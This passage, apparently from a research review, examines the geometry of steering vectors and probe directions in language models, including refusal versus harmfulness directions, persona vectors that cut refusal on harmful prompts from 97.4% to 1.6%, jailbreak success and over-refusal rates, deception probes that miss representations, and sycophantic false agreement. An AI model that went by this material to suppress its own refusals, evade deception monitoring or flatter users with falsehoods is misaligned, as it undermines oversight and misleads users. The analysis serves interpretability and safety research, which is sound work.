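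Entesari and colleagues studied the KL divergence over a whole response when a steering vector is added at each position just before the output. Changing one token also changes the text that later tokens depend on. They prove that this indirect effect is negligible in the gradient for small enough steps and a fixed response length, so summing the next-token KL divergences is accurate to first order. Their proof does not cover middle layers, where a vector added at one position can also affect later tokens through attention.

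Picozzi's results on reference prompts give some evidence for middle layers. The averaged metric used only the next token after each prompt, but the resulting vectors also changed the model's predictions less along the rest of the reference texts. Euclidean steering produced about 3 to 6 times as much total KL divergence along those texts. A more direct solution for comparing concepts would be to include in J the logits at later positions.

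### Concepts the model represents but does not express

Some displacements have no immediate effect on the output. G gives them zero length, so it is only positive semidefinite, not strictly an inner product. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes these as directions locally indistinguishable in their predictive effects. Park and colleagues give the example of a context where only "father" and "uncle" have appreciable probability. At the last layer, a displacement that makes female words more likely but doesn't favour either of these words over the other has almost zero length under G, even if the model represents gender clearly.

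The same can happen in middle layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied five kinds of prompt with single-token answers, such as arithmetic and capital cities, in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15 of 26, a small trained network could recover the correct answer from the activation more than 70% of the time, but adding a difference in means at the middle layer had no effect on the output. Steering worked only at late layers. Billa's explanation is that the information is present in a nonlinear form, so a better steering vector might have worked.

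A displacement's whole angle can also be determined by a small effect on the output. Acharya and colleagues found that differences between activations lie mostly along directions in which the unembedding vectors vary little. When they injected concept vectors into Gemma and Llama models, the high-variance directions disrupted the models' predictions significantly more than the low-variance ones. A cosine based on output effects may therefore depend mainly on a small part of each concept vector. Reporting u'Gu and v'Gv with the cosine would show whether either displacement has an appreciable effect.

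G is of limited use for detecting deception because it measures a displacement by its effect on the next-token prediction. If a model represents that a statement is false but this representation barely affects the prediction, the corresponding displacement has almost no length under G. A probe may still detect the representation, and the covariance-weighted cosine can compare that probe with others because it depends on activations rather than output.

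## Orthogonal directions and independent effects

Researchers often take a cosine near zero as a sign that a model handles two concepts independently. "Independently" can mean at least four things here:

- zero cosine: the two concepts' displacements are orthogonal under a stated inner product;
- no correlation: across a dataset, how strongly a text expresses one concept has no linear relationship with how strongly it expresses the other;
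- clean readout: each concept's probe gives a score of zero to the other concept's displacement;
- selective intervention: adding or removing one concept's displacement leaves the other concept unchanged in later layers and in the output.

None of these is the same as causal separability, which concerns the combinations of values that can occur in text.

### Reading two concepts that are not orthogonal

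Garg and colleagues illustrate clean readout with two concepts, whether a text is about cats and whether it is happy. To put numbers on their example, let the cat displacement be (1, 0) and the happiness displacement (0.6, 0.8). Their raw cosine is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. A text with a cat value of 2 and a happiness value of 3 has the activation

2(1, 0) + 3(0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4).

The cat probe (1, −0.75) gives this activation a score of 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, and the happiness probe (0, 1.25) gives it a score of 3. Both scores are exact because each probe is orthogonal to the other concept's displacement. If we used the cat displacement as a probe, the score would be 3.8, with 1.8 of it coming from happiness.

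The angle between the displacements still matters when activations are noisy. For two displacements of length 1 with cosine c, a clean probe must have length at least 1/√(1 − c²), and noise that is equal in all directions affects the score in proportion to the probe's length. This minimum length is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and 3.2 for a cosine of 0.95. If the noise is uneven, the relevant cosine is the one between the displacements after whitening by the noise covariance.

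Small amounts of interference can also add up. If 20 other concepts are present and the probe gives each of their displacements a score of 0.01, the total error is 0.2. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of coordinates needed for accurate linear readout grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts present at once. For nonlinear readout, the number of coordinates needed grows only roughly in proportion to the number of concepts present.

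Adding the cat displacement to an activation raises the cat reading and leaves the happiness reading unchanged. Projecting out the cat displacement in the usual Euclidean way turns (3.8, 2.4) into (0, 2.4), which keeps the happiness reading at 3 but takes the cat reading from 2 past 0 to −1.8. To remove the cat concept exactly, we subtract the cat displacement times the cat reading, 2(1, 0). This leaves (1.8, 2.4), with a cat reading of 0 and a happiness reading of 3.

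### A case for each pair

Any two of the four conditions can come apart:

| Holds | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero cosine | No correlation | Displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1) for cats and happiness, in a dataset where most texts about cats are happy and most others are not |
| Clean readout | Zero cosine | The cat and happiness vectors above |
| Clean readout | No correlation | The same vectors in the same dataset, since a probe's score for a displacement does not depend on how often the concepts occur together |
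| Zero cosine | Selective intervention | Displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1), where a later layer adds half the first coordinate to the second |
| Clean readout | Selective intervention | Probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) for those displacements, with the same later layer |
| No correlation | Selective intervention | A model that refuses requests because they seem harmful, tested on prompts chosen so that it refuses equal shares of harmful and harmless ones |

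In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on sentences generated from a grammar that controlled voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they knew the true value of each concept. Correlations of up to 0.5 between two concepts in the training data made little difference to how well probes recovered the concepts. Most sparse autoencoder features predicted only one concept, but steering the best feature for one concept often changed several others, even in idealised settings.

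The effects of different features rarely interacted, but Mueller and colleagues point out that this does not make the features selective. For example, a feature might always increase positive sentiment by two units and past tense by one, regardless of what the other features do. Using it to change sentiment would therefore also change tense.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

Two orthogonal vectors can also have nearly the same effect when added to a model's activations. A 2024 forum experiment started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code when added at layer 8. The researcher then used gradient descent to find an orthogonal vector that produced similar activations at layer 16, and repeated the search, requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. This produced more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made the model write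 code, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The new vectors had to be about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher scaled some of them down to 7, the model stopped producing code.

The researcher suggested that the model might store a common concept redundantly, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with its other concepts. If so, rarer behaviours should have fewer vectors. On a closer look, there were about 800 vectors for two rarer behaviours as well, although an initial comparison had seemed to show fewer. Another suggestion was that the vectors push the model into abnormal states. Their length supports this, but they also worked on other prompts, which counts somewhat against it. One commenter proposed that each vector makes the model produce a particular token common in code, after which it continues in code.

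Other commenters suggested that all the vectors share a small component along one direction that produces code. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if only the first coordinate affects the output, they have the same effect. Their cosine under the output-sensitivity metric would be 1. In 2,048 dimensions, there are 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 and whose first coordinate is always 1, so 800 orthogonal vectors could all have the same effect.

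A test with averages supports this explanation. The average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code, but the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length is shorter than each vector by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Averages of the coding vectors did produce code once the researcher scaled them back up. We would expect this if the shared component accumulates while the rest partly cancels.

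However, the shared component must be small. The squared cosines between any direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors can have a typical cosine of at most 0.035 with the coding direction. For a vector of length 20, that gives a component of 0.7 along the coding direction. A random vector of the same length typically has a component of 0.44, which is positive half the time. If the effect were linear and depended on a single direction, many random vectors of length 20 should come fairly close to producing code. Testing random vectors would show whether something more complicated is happening.

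In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) apply the same reasoning to steering vectors in general and conclude that, for small enough steps, adding a displacement that has no effect on the logits changes nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they compared differences in means with the first principal component for five traits, including truthfulness and politeness. The raw cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, which weakens this evidence. They also added random orthogonal vectors of length 1 to the steering vectors and found little change, but they had not scaled the steering vectors to length 1, so these additions may have been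 relatively small.

### Orthogonal directions that interact in later layers

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether two orthogonal directions related to refusal were independent. The first, v, was the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They found the second, r, by gradient descent, constrained to be orthogonal to v. They then measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation at every layer, using 128 harmful instructions.

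If v has length 1, projecting it out of an activation h leaves the dot product with r unchanged at that point:

r'(h − vv'h) = r'h − (r'v)(v'h) = r'h.

But later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs can have components along r. In Gemma 2 2B, removing r reduced how strongly later activations expressed v, and removing v likewise affected r.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered. To find such directions, they penalized squared changes in these cosines during training. They found several refusal directions that barely affected one another's expression. Removing more of these directions together had a larger effect on refusal,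 which suggests that they act through partly different mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that training all the directions on the same target responses may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

Representational independence still depends on the Euclidean inner product, because the test uses each direction both to change activations and to read them. The cat and happiness displacements would fail the test, because projecting out the cat displacement lowers the cosine between the activation and the happiness displacement from 0.93 to 0.80, even though the happiness probe's reading stays at 3. The projection can also change the cosine by shortening the activation. Shortening increases the magnitude of the cosine with an orthogonal direction, so it cannot explain the weaker expression that Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

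Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested forced orthogonality on vectors for the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and neuroticism. They steered two models with each vector in the positive and negative directions, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. In LLaMA-3-8B, the average difference in ratings between the two directions was 3.1 points for the intended trait, and also 3.1 for the most affected other trait. After they made the vectors exactly orthogonal, the difference was still 3.1 for the intended trait and 2.9 for the most affected other trait, and the answers were less fluent. Some of the apparent side effects could come from GPT-4o-mini's ratings, for example if it tends to rate agreeable-sounding answers as more conscientious.

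A shared component may explain why forcing the vectors to be orthogonal helped so little. Bhandari and colleagues used a symmetric method that treats all five vectors alike. If every pair of the original vectors has the same positive cosine, each orthogonalised vector still has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with their average direction. Any behaviour that depends on that direction will still respond to all five.

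*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also reports that orthogonalising trait vectors barely changed behaviour. Its Big Five vectors were nearly orthogonal to begin with, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found substantial overlap between theirs. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for autonomy, persistence, tool use, deference and risk calibration had cosines of at most 0.086 without being orthogonalised, yet they all shifted the same tendency to act with more or less agency.

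### When raw cosines predict the effects of steering

Raw cosines between steering vectors give some information about how much the vectors interfere with each other. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) added pairs of trait vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured interference by how much one trait's score varied, in standard deviations, as they changed the strength of the other trait's vector. Interference averaged 1.51 for pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87. For wealth-seeking and myopia, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.03, it was 0.57 for one trait's score and 0.32 for the other's.

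Some traits are easier to shift than others, so it is fairer to compare the effects of different vectors on the same trait. The table makes this comparison for wealth-seeking.

| Second vector | Raw cosine with wealth-seeking | Interference with wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Myopia | 0.03 | 0.57 |

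Interference falls as the cosine falls, but nearly three quarters of it remains when the vectors are almost orthogonal.

Ogasawara and colleagues also tried coordinates in which the two steering vectors lie along separate axes. Each new coordinate is the reading of a clean probe, as in the cat and happiness example. Setting these coordinates to chosen values, instead of adding fixed vectors, reduced the average interference for the high-cosine pairs from 1.51 to 0.83. When they set the traits one after the other without orthogonalising, interference was 0.98 for the first trait and 0.36 for the second. Orthogonalising made the order irrelevant but did not eliminate interference.

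The raw cosine has also predicted how reliably a single steering vector works. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, they took 250 prompts, subtracted the activation for an answer without the behaviour from the activation for an answer with it, and averaged the 250 differences to get the steering vector. They measured directional agreement as the average raw cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector.

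Behaviours with higher directional agreement had larger average steering effects on new prompts. They also had fewer prompts on which steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. This happened on about a third of prompts overall, and on 3% to 50% of prompts for individual behaviours.

The length of the steering vector explains part of the link between directional agreement and effect size. If all the differences have length L and their average is the steering vector s, directional agreement equals ‖s‖/L, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours (agreement of about 0.5) and more than four times as long for the least steerable (agreement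 below 0.25). Braun and colleagues added each steering vector without rescaling it, so behaviours with low agreement tended to be steered with shorter vectors. This does not easily explain why steering those behaviours more often had the opposite of the intended effect, since shortening a vector should reduce its effect without reversing it, at least for small steps.

The result supports the claim that, within one model and layer and with one prompt format, a behaviour tends to be easier to steer when the angles between its displacements are smaller. It doesn't show whether two behaviours are independent. It also doesn't show that the Euclidean inner product is the best choice, because Braun and colleagues did not compare it with others.

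Changing the prompt format shows further limits to what raw cosines predict. Steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven formats had pairwise cosines as low as 0.07, but they performed similarly on average and tended to work well for the same behaviours. Their effects on individual prompts were much less consistent, and for some pairs of formats they were negatively correlated. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts raised directional agreement, probably because the pairs shared more wording, but no format was clearly better for steering. High agreement can help identify steerable behaviours, but raising it by changing the prompts does not necessarily make steering more reliable.

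## Are harmfulness and refusal separate directions?

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Arditi and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at a token just after the instruction. Adding this direction to activations on harmless prompts made the models refuse them.

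Directions built this way can be useful predictors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) compared one such direction with steering vectors for other behaviours, such as sycophancy. In five of six models, the raw cosine between the direction and each vector explained at least 85% of the variation in how those vectors changed the success rate of one jailbreak attack. But calling it a "refusal direction" is an interpretation, because the contrast used to build it sorts prompts by their content, not by whether the model refuses them.

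### A contrast that mixes content and behaviour

Suppose that, at a given token, a harmful prompt shifts the activation by a vector a, and a coming refusal shifts it by b. Let p be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and q the share of harmless ones. Different contrasts then give different vectors:

| Contrast | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| Harmful minus harmless, all prompts | a + (p − q)b |
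| Refused minus answered, harmful prompts only | b |
| Harmful minus harmless, refused prompts only | a |

A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and few harmless ones, so the first contrast gives about a + b. Sorting the same prompts by the model's response gives almost the same two groups and therefore almost the same vector. To tell a from b, we need prompts whose harmfulness doesn't match the model's response, such as harmless requests that the model refuses.

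### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues used such prompts in their July 2025 paper. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the template tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's turn.

At each position, Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster from harmful prompts that the model refused and another from harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which cluster the remaining prompts were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless prompts that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, both groups were instead closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. Zhao and colleagues therefore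 call the difference between the clusters a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

In the simple model above, this test compares the lengths of a and b. Relative to the answered harmless prompts, the refused harmful prompts are at a + b and the answered harmful prompts are at a. The answered harmful prompts are therefore at distance ‖b‖ from the harmful cluster and ‖a‖ from the harmless one. The clustering result means that a is longer than b at the end of the instruction and shorter than b at the end of the template. Each position can still encode both concepts. For example, if a and b are orthogonal and the ratio of their lengths is 2 to 1 at the first position and 1 to 2 at the second, the clusters behave as observed, but the difference vectors a + b at the two positions have a cosine of 0.8.

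The cosine that Zhao and colleagues give for Llama 2 is much lower, around 0.1. If a and b were orthogonal and each kept the same direction at both positions, a cosine of 0.1 would require each position to encode its own concept about 20 times as strongly as the other concept. Alternatively, the model may represent the same concept along different directions at the two tokens. Attention heads copy information between tokens through linear maps, which can rotate it.

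Chua and colleagues report how the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer in two newer models. They computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so the directions differ only in token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine peaks around layer 12, where they describe the directions as tightly coupled, and drops in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises at layer 28. Whether the directions are nearly orthogonal therefore depends on the layer, at least in Llama.

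### Whether steering changes the judgement or only the reply

Adding either direction to the activations on a harmless prompt can make the model refuse, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". They chose this wording so that a model that classifies the prompt as harmful should answer "Certainly", even though that sounds like agreement. The table shows the typical results.

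| Prompt | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" (added) |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" (added) |

Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No" on harmless prompts and changed it from "Certainly" to "No" on harmful ones. If the refusal direction were just another estimate of harmfulness, adding it should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly", as the harmfulness direction does. This is good evidence that the two directions are distinct.

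The test is less conclusive about whether steering along the refusal direction changes the model's judgement of harm, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless prompt and a refusal-like word. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the "refusal rate" in this experiment is the rate of answering "No", and that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description. They added that without the forced choice, the steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No".

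A push towards refusal-like words could make a change in the model's judgement hard to detect. Suppose that adding the refusal direction raises the log-odds of "No" by 5 through word choice, but also raises the model's estimate of harm, which lowers those log-odds by 2. The net change is +3, so the answer looks like an unchanged judgement of "harmless". The two effects could be separated by reversing the question, so that the model must say "Certainly" when the prompt is safe and "No" when it could cause harm. Both effects would then raise the log-odds of "No", for a change of +7. Half the difference between 7 and 3 gives the effect of the higher harm estimate, 2, assuming that the push towards "No" is equally strong under both wordings.

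Adding the refusal direction can make the model refuse a prompt without making it call the prompt harmful, but adding the harmfulness direction changes both the judgement and the refusal. At most, then, only the refusal intervention seems selective in the previous section's sense. We would expect this if the model uses harmfulness as an input to its decision to refuse, in which case harmfulness and refusal are distinct but not independent.

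The main evidence that the directions are distinct is the steering test, which needs no inner product because it only involves adding vectors and reading the model's answers. Scaling the two vectors to equal length would require an inner product, but the choice of inner product would affect the strength of the effects and would be unlikely to make them opposite. The cosine of 0.1 adds little evidence, since the steering results are equally compatible with a cosine of 0.6.

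Zhao and colleagues also used the clusters at the end of the instruction to detect harmful prompts. On jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, this detector was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content. The detector measures distances, so its results depend on the inner product, but no choice of inner product guarantees its accuracy. The result supports the claim that information about harm remains available when the model does not refuse.

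### Putting the cosine through the checks

With 3,584 coordinates, as in Qwen2.5-7B, the chance level for random directions is 0.017. The cosines of 0.05 to 0.17 are 3 to 10 times that, but if the effective dimension were 100, the chance level would be 0.1 and most of these values would be indistinguishable from zero. No published study seems to report a shuffled-label baseline for harmfulness and refusal. Such a baseline would need the same shuffle at both positions, so that each prompt's two activations stay paired.

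Using the same prompts for both directions probably raises their cosine. Both are computed by subtracting activations on the same harmless prompts, and any incidental difference between the two datasets, such as prompt length, affects both. The shared baseline has a weaker effect here than when both directions come from one token, because the harmless mean is a different vector at each position. Neither effect would easily explain a low cosine. Sampling noise could lower the cosine, but in Varshney's measurements a few hundred prompts per class gave very stable directions for harmful against harmless prompts.

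Whitening is harder to apply because the activations at the two positions have different covariances. Suppose the harmfulness displacement is (3, 1) and the refusal displacement is (1, −3), so their raw cosine is 0. If the covariance is diag(9, 1) at the end of the instruction and diag(1, 9) at the end of the template, the results are:

| Covariance used for whitening | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
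| None | 0 | 90° |
| End of the instruction | −0.62 | 129° |
| End of the template | 0.62 | 51° |

Whitening each direction with its own covariance makes the angle between them arbitrary, because whitening matrices are unique only up to a rotation. A whitened cosine therefore needs one covariance for both directions, ideally from the position where the researcher plans to use them. No one seems to have published a whitened cosine between harmfulness and refusal.

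The check with another estimator gives the clearest warning. Chua and colleagues also built harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's responses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt and response versions of the same concept had these cosines:

| Layer | Harmfulness, prompt and response | Refusal, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

At layer 12, the prompt and response versions of the refusal direction are about as far apart as the harmfulness and refusal directions are on the prompt side in most layers. The response versions also use a different contrast and average over many tokens, so position isn't the only difference. Still, a cosine of 0.1 between directions from different positions is weak evidence that they represent different concepts. Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, because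 at layer 27 the two versions of each concept's direction stay aligned, while directions for different concepts are nearly orthogonal across positions.

A single vector may also be too simple to represent refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that attention heads in GPT-OSS and OLMo models produce refusal through many small contributions to a shared channel, consistent with a bottleneck of 8 to 15 dimensions. If refusal had ten orthogonal directions, and harmfulness had a cosine of 0.1 with the first and 0.3 with each of the others, then the best-aligned direction in their span would have a cosine of √(0.1² + 9 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.91 with harmfulness. A researcher who used only the first direction would still report that harmfulness and refusal are nearly orthogonal.

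Harmfulness may not be a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A forum post, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, likewise reports that subcategories of harm in Olmo 3 7B do not converge to one direction. The cosine between "harmfulness" and "refusal" can therefore depend on the mix of harmful prompts. Refusal directions may be consistent only for safety refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that these cluster together, separately from refusals due to missing capabilities or unclear requests.

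### Refusal vectors from harmful prompts only

The second contrast in the first table avoids much of the mixture. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build a refusal vector for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The vector is the activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the activation on harmful prompts that it answers, both read at the last template token. Because both groups are harmful, much of *a* cancels. Some may remain, since a model is more likely to refuse blatantly harmful requests than borderline ones. Matching the two groups by severity would reduce what remains.

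Kwon and colleagues steer the model only if the cosine between the prompt's final activation and the refusal vector, averaged over all layers, is positive. This cosine depends on the mean common to all activations, unlike a cosine between two differences in means, so a different common mean could change which prompts trigger steering.

They compared this refusal trigger with Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness clusters in Llama-3.1. The clusters missed many harmful prompts from new datasets, while the trigger separated harmful prompts from mathematics questions more consistently. However, they describe building both from a harmful dataset and a harmless one, so the comparison may not have tested the vector built from harmful prompts alone.

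They steer first towards refusal and then increasingly towards explanations and safe alternatives. The second vector is exactly orthogonal to the refusal vector because they project out the overlap, so the zero cosine is not a finding about the model. They report more constructive safe responses to harmful prompts and preserved performance on harmless tasks.

A fairer test of Zhao and colleagues' claim would compare the refusal vector built only from harmful prompts with a harmfulness vector built only from prompts that the model refuses (the third contrast in the table). Taking both vectors from the same token would remove the difference in position, and restricting the prompts would remove most of the mixing of harmfulness with refusal. No one seems to have published this cosine.

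### Training the two directions together

Chua and colleagues treat the separation between harmfulness and refusal as a weakness. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, one kind of jailbreak prompt scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, while another showed the reverse. The second kind, made up of rewritten requests, scored lower on harmfulness than ordinary harmless prompts. They suggest that the model represents these requests as especially safe. But the harmfulness direction comes from two datasets that also differ in style, so the low score could partly reflect wording.

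The fine-tuning method HARC is designed to make both the harmfulness and refusal directions active on harmful inputs. It penalises the cosine between an activation and either direction if it is below 0.5 on harmful prompts or above zero on harmless ones. It does the same with the response directions, trains the model to produce refusals, and discourages changes to the model's predictions on harmless inputs. None of these terms includes the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions, but that cosine still rose in the trained layers and stayed higher in later ones. It barely changed in earlier layers.

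The table compares the original models with HARC and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is the average over four jailbreak methods, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark that the model refuses.

| Model | Version | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
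| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC does better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of coupling the directions. HARC's training also penalizes changes to predictions on harmless inputs, which ordinary fine-tuning does not. This penalty has the largest weight in HARC's training and could explain much of the lower over-refusal. Training the model to refuse more reliably could also increase both the cosine and robustness.

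Chua and colleagues conclude that harmfulness and refusal are also separate on the response side across five model families. The Qwen2.5-7B results fit this conclusion poorly, with a cosine of 0.42 at layer 12 and 0.69 at layer 27. The layer 27 value is just below the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues took as evidence of a shared direction.

The cosine of 0.69 is more striking given how Chua and colleagues compute the response directions. Let A, B and C be the mean activations on harmful answers, refusals and harmless answers. The harmfulness direction is A − C and the refusal direction is B − A, so A appears with opposite signs. If the three means were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine would be −0.5, so the shared mean cannot explain a high positive value. The harmful answers lie roughly between the harmless answers and the refusals, so moving from harmless to harmful answers also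 moves part of the way towards refusals.

The comparison across five families also takes each model's cosines at a layer chosen by a score, which is high when directions for different concepts are close to orthogonal and directions for the same concept are aligned. This choice favours the pattern that the comparison reports. Even so, Chua and colleagues found the prompt directions more entangled in Mistral and Qwen than in Llama and Gemma. Cosines at all layers, which they report for the prompt directions in Llama and Qwen, are better evidence.

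### Refusal and persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026), Zhong and Li built a "compliant persona" direction for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 20, its raw cosine with a refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, while the cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.045 in magnitude. Zhong and Li describe the two directions as approximately orthogonal and conclude that direct cancellation cannot explain the effect of persona on refusal.

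That inference leaves out the length of the added vector. Adding a vector of length 10 whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 moves an activation by −1.8 along that direction, which could cancel a refusal component of 1.8. A direct test would make the persona vector orthogonal to the refusal direction before adding it, but none of Zhong and Li's 11 conditions does this.

Adding the persona vector reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. So a modest cosine accompanied a very large effect on behaviour. Zhong and Li then projected the persona direction out again. In Llama, doing so at the same layer restored refusal to 96.8%, but this is almost guaranteed. For an activation h and a persona direction v of length 1, adding αv and then projecting out v gives

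h + αv − (v'h + α)v = h − (v'h)v.

The added vector disappears for any value of α, so the result shows only that the model can still refuse without its original component along v.

Projecting out the persona direction two layers after the addition is more informative, because the intervening layers have already responded to the added vector. This restored refusal to 85.9% in Llama, while projecting out a random direction at that layer left it at 1.6%. Four layers later, projecting out the persona direction restored refusal to only 49.8%. Projecting it out two layers before the addition did almost nothing, because the vector had not been added yet. The pattern therefore partly reflects where Zhong and Li added the vector, so it is weaker evidence of where the model normally combines persona and refusal.

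They also added the refusal direction back. In Llama, adding it at an early layer left refusal at 2.6%, but adding it at two late layers raised it to 65.5%. They conclude that persona affects whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. The early-layer result is hard to interpret, because one automated judge flagged 98.1% of those replies as unsafe while another found almost no harmful information in them.

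The directions may also not represent what their names suggest. Zhong and Li compute the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues do, by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, so it mixes harmfulness with refusal. They compute the persona direction by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions that include refusing and withholding information, so it may be largely a refusal direction with the sign reversed. The low cosine could then mean that the "refusal" vector contains a lot of harmfulness and the "persona" vector contains little. Computing the persona vector's cosine with a refusal vector from harmful prompts only, at the same token and layer, would help test this.

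## Is honesty orthogonal to sycophancy?

A model that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 to please a user is being both dishonest and sycophantic. The angle between the honesty and sycophancy directions can vary greatly with how researchers define the two concepts, because each pair of definitions gives its own pair of directions. Honesty can mean making true statements, sticking to the answer the model would otherwise give, or following an instruction to be honest. Sycophancy can mean agreeing with the user, agreeing only when the user is wrong, dropping a correct answer under pressure, or flattery.

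### How the definitions set the angle

Suppose that the activation at the end of a reply contains T if the reply is true and −T if it is false, plus A if it agrees with the user and −A if it disagrees. Let T and A be orthogonal and equally long. There are then four kinds of reply:

| | True reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement, T + A | Sycophantic agreement, −T + A |
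| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement, T − A | Incorrect disagreement, −T − A |

If all four are equally common, subtracting the mean of the false replies from the mean of the true ones gives an honesty direction of 2T. The sycophancy direction depends on which replies we compare.

| Contrast used for sycophancy | Difference in means | Cosine with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement minus disagreement | 2A | 0 |
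| Sycophantic agreement minus all other replies | (4/3)(−T + A) | −0.71 |
| Sycophantic agreement minus correct disagreement | −2T + 2A | −0.71 |
| Sycophantic minus genuine agreement | −2T | −1 |

Most of these contrasts appear in published work. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, compares agreement with disagreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare sycophantic agreement with all other replies, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement. For the same model, one paper could therefore find that honesty and sycophancy are orthogonal and another that they are exact opposites.

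Bajwa and Poesio compare sycophantic agreement with a mixture of 71% correct disagreement and 29% genuine agreement, which gives a cosine of −0.82 in this simple model. On such a mixture, a probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.86. Their best probe reached 0.976 on held-out examples of the training type but 0.879 on arithmetic. If the arithmetic examples have a similar mixture, the probe may be detecting little more than agreement there. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this.

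Their deception direction is also based on a different meaning of honesty. It reflects whether the instruction given before the same true statement was to be honest or deceptive, so it need not contain T.

### Truth probes on sycophantic lies

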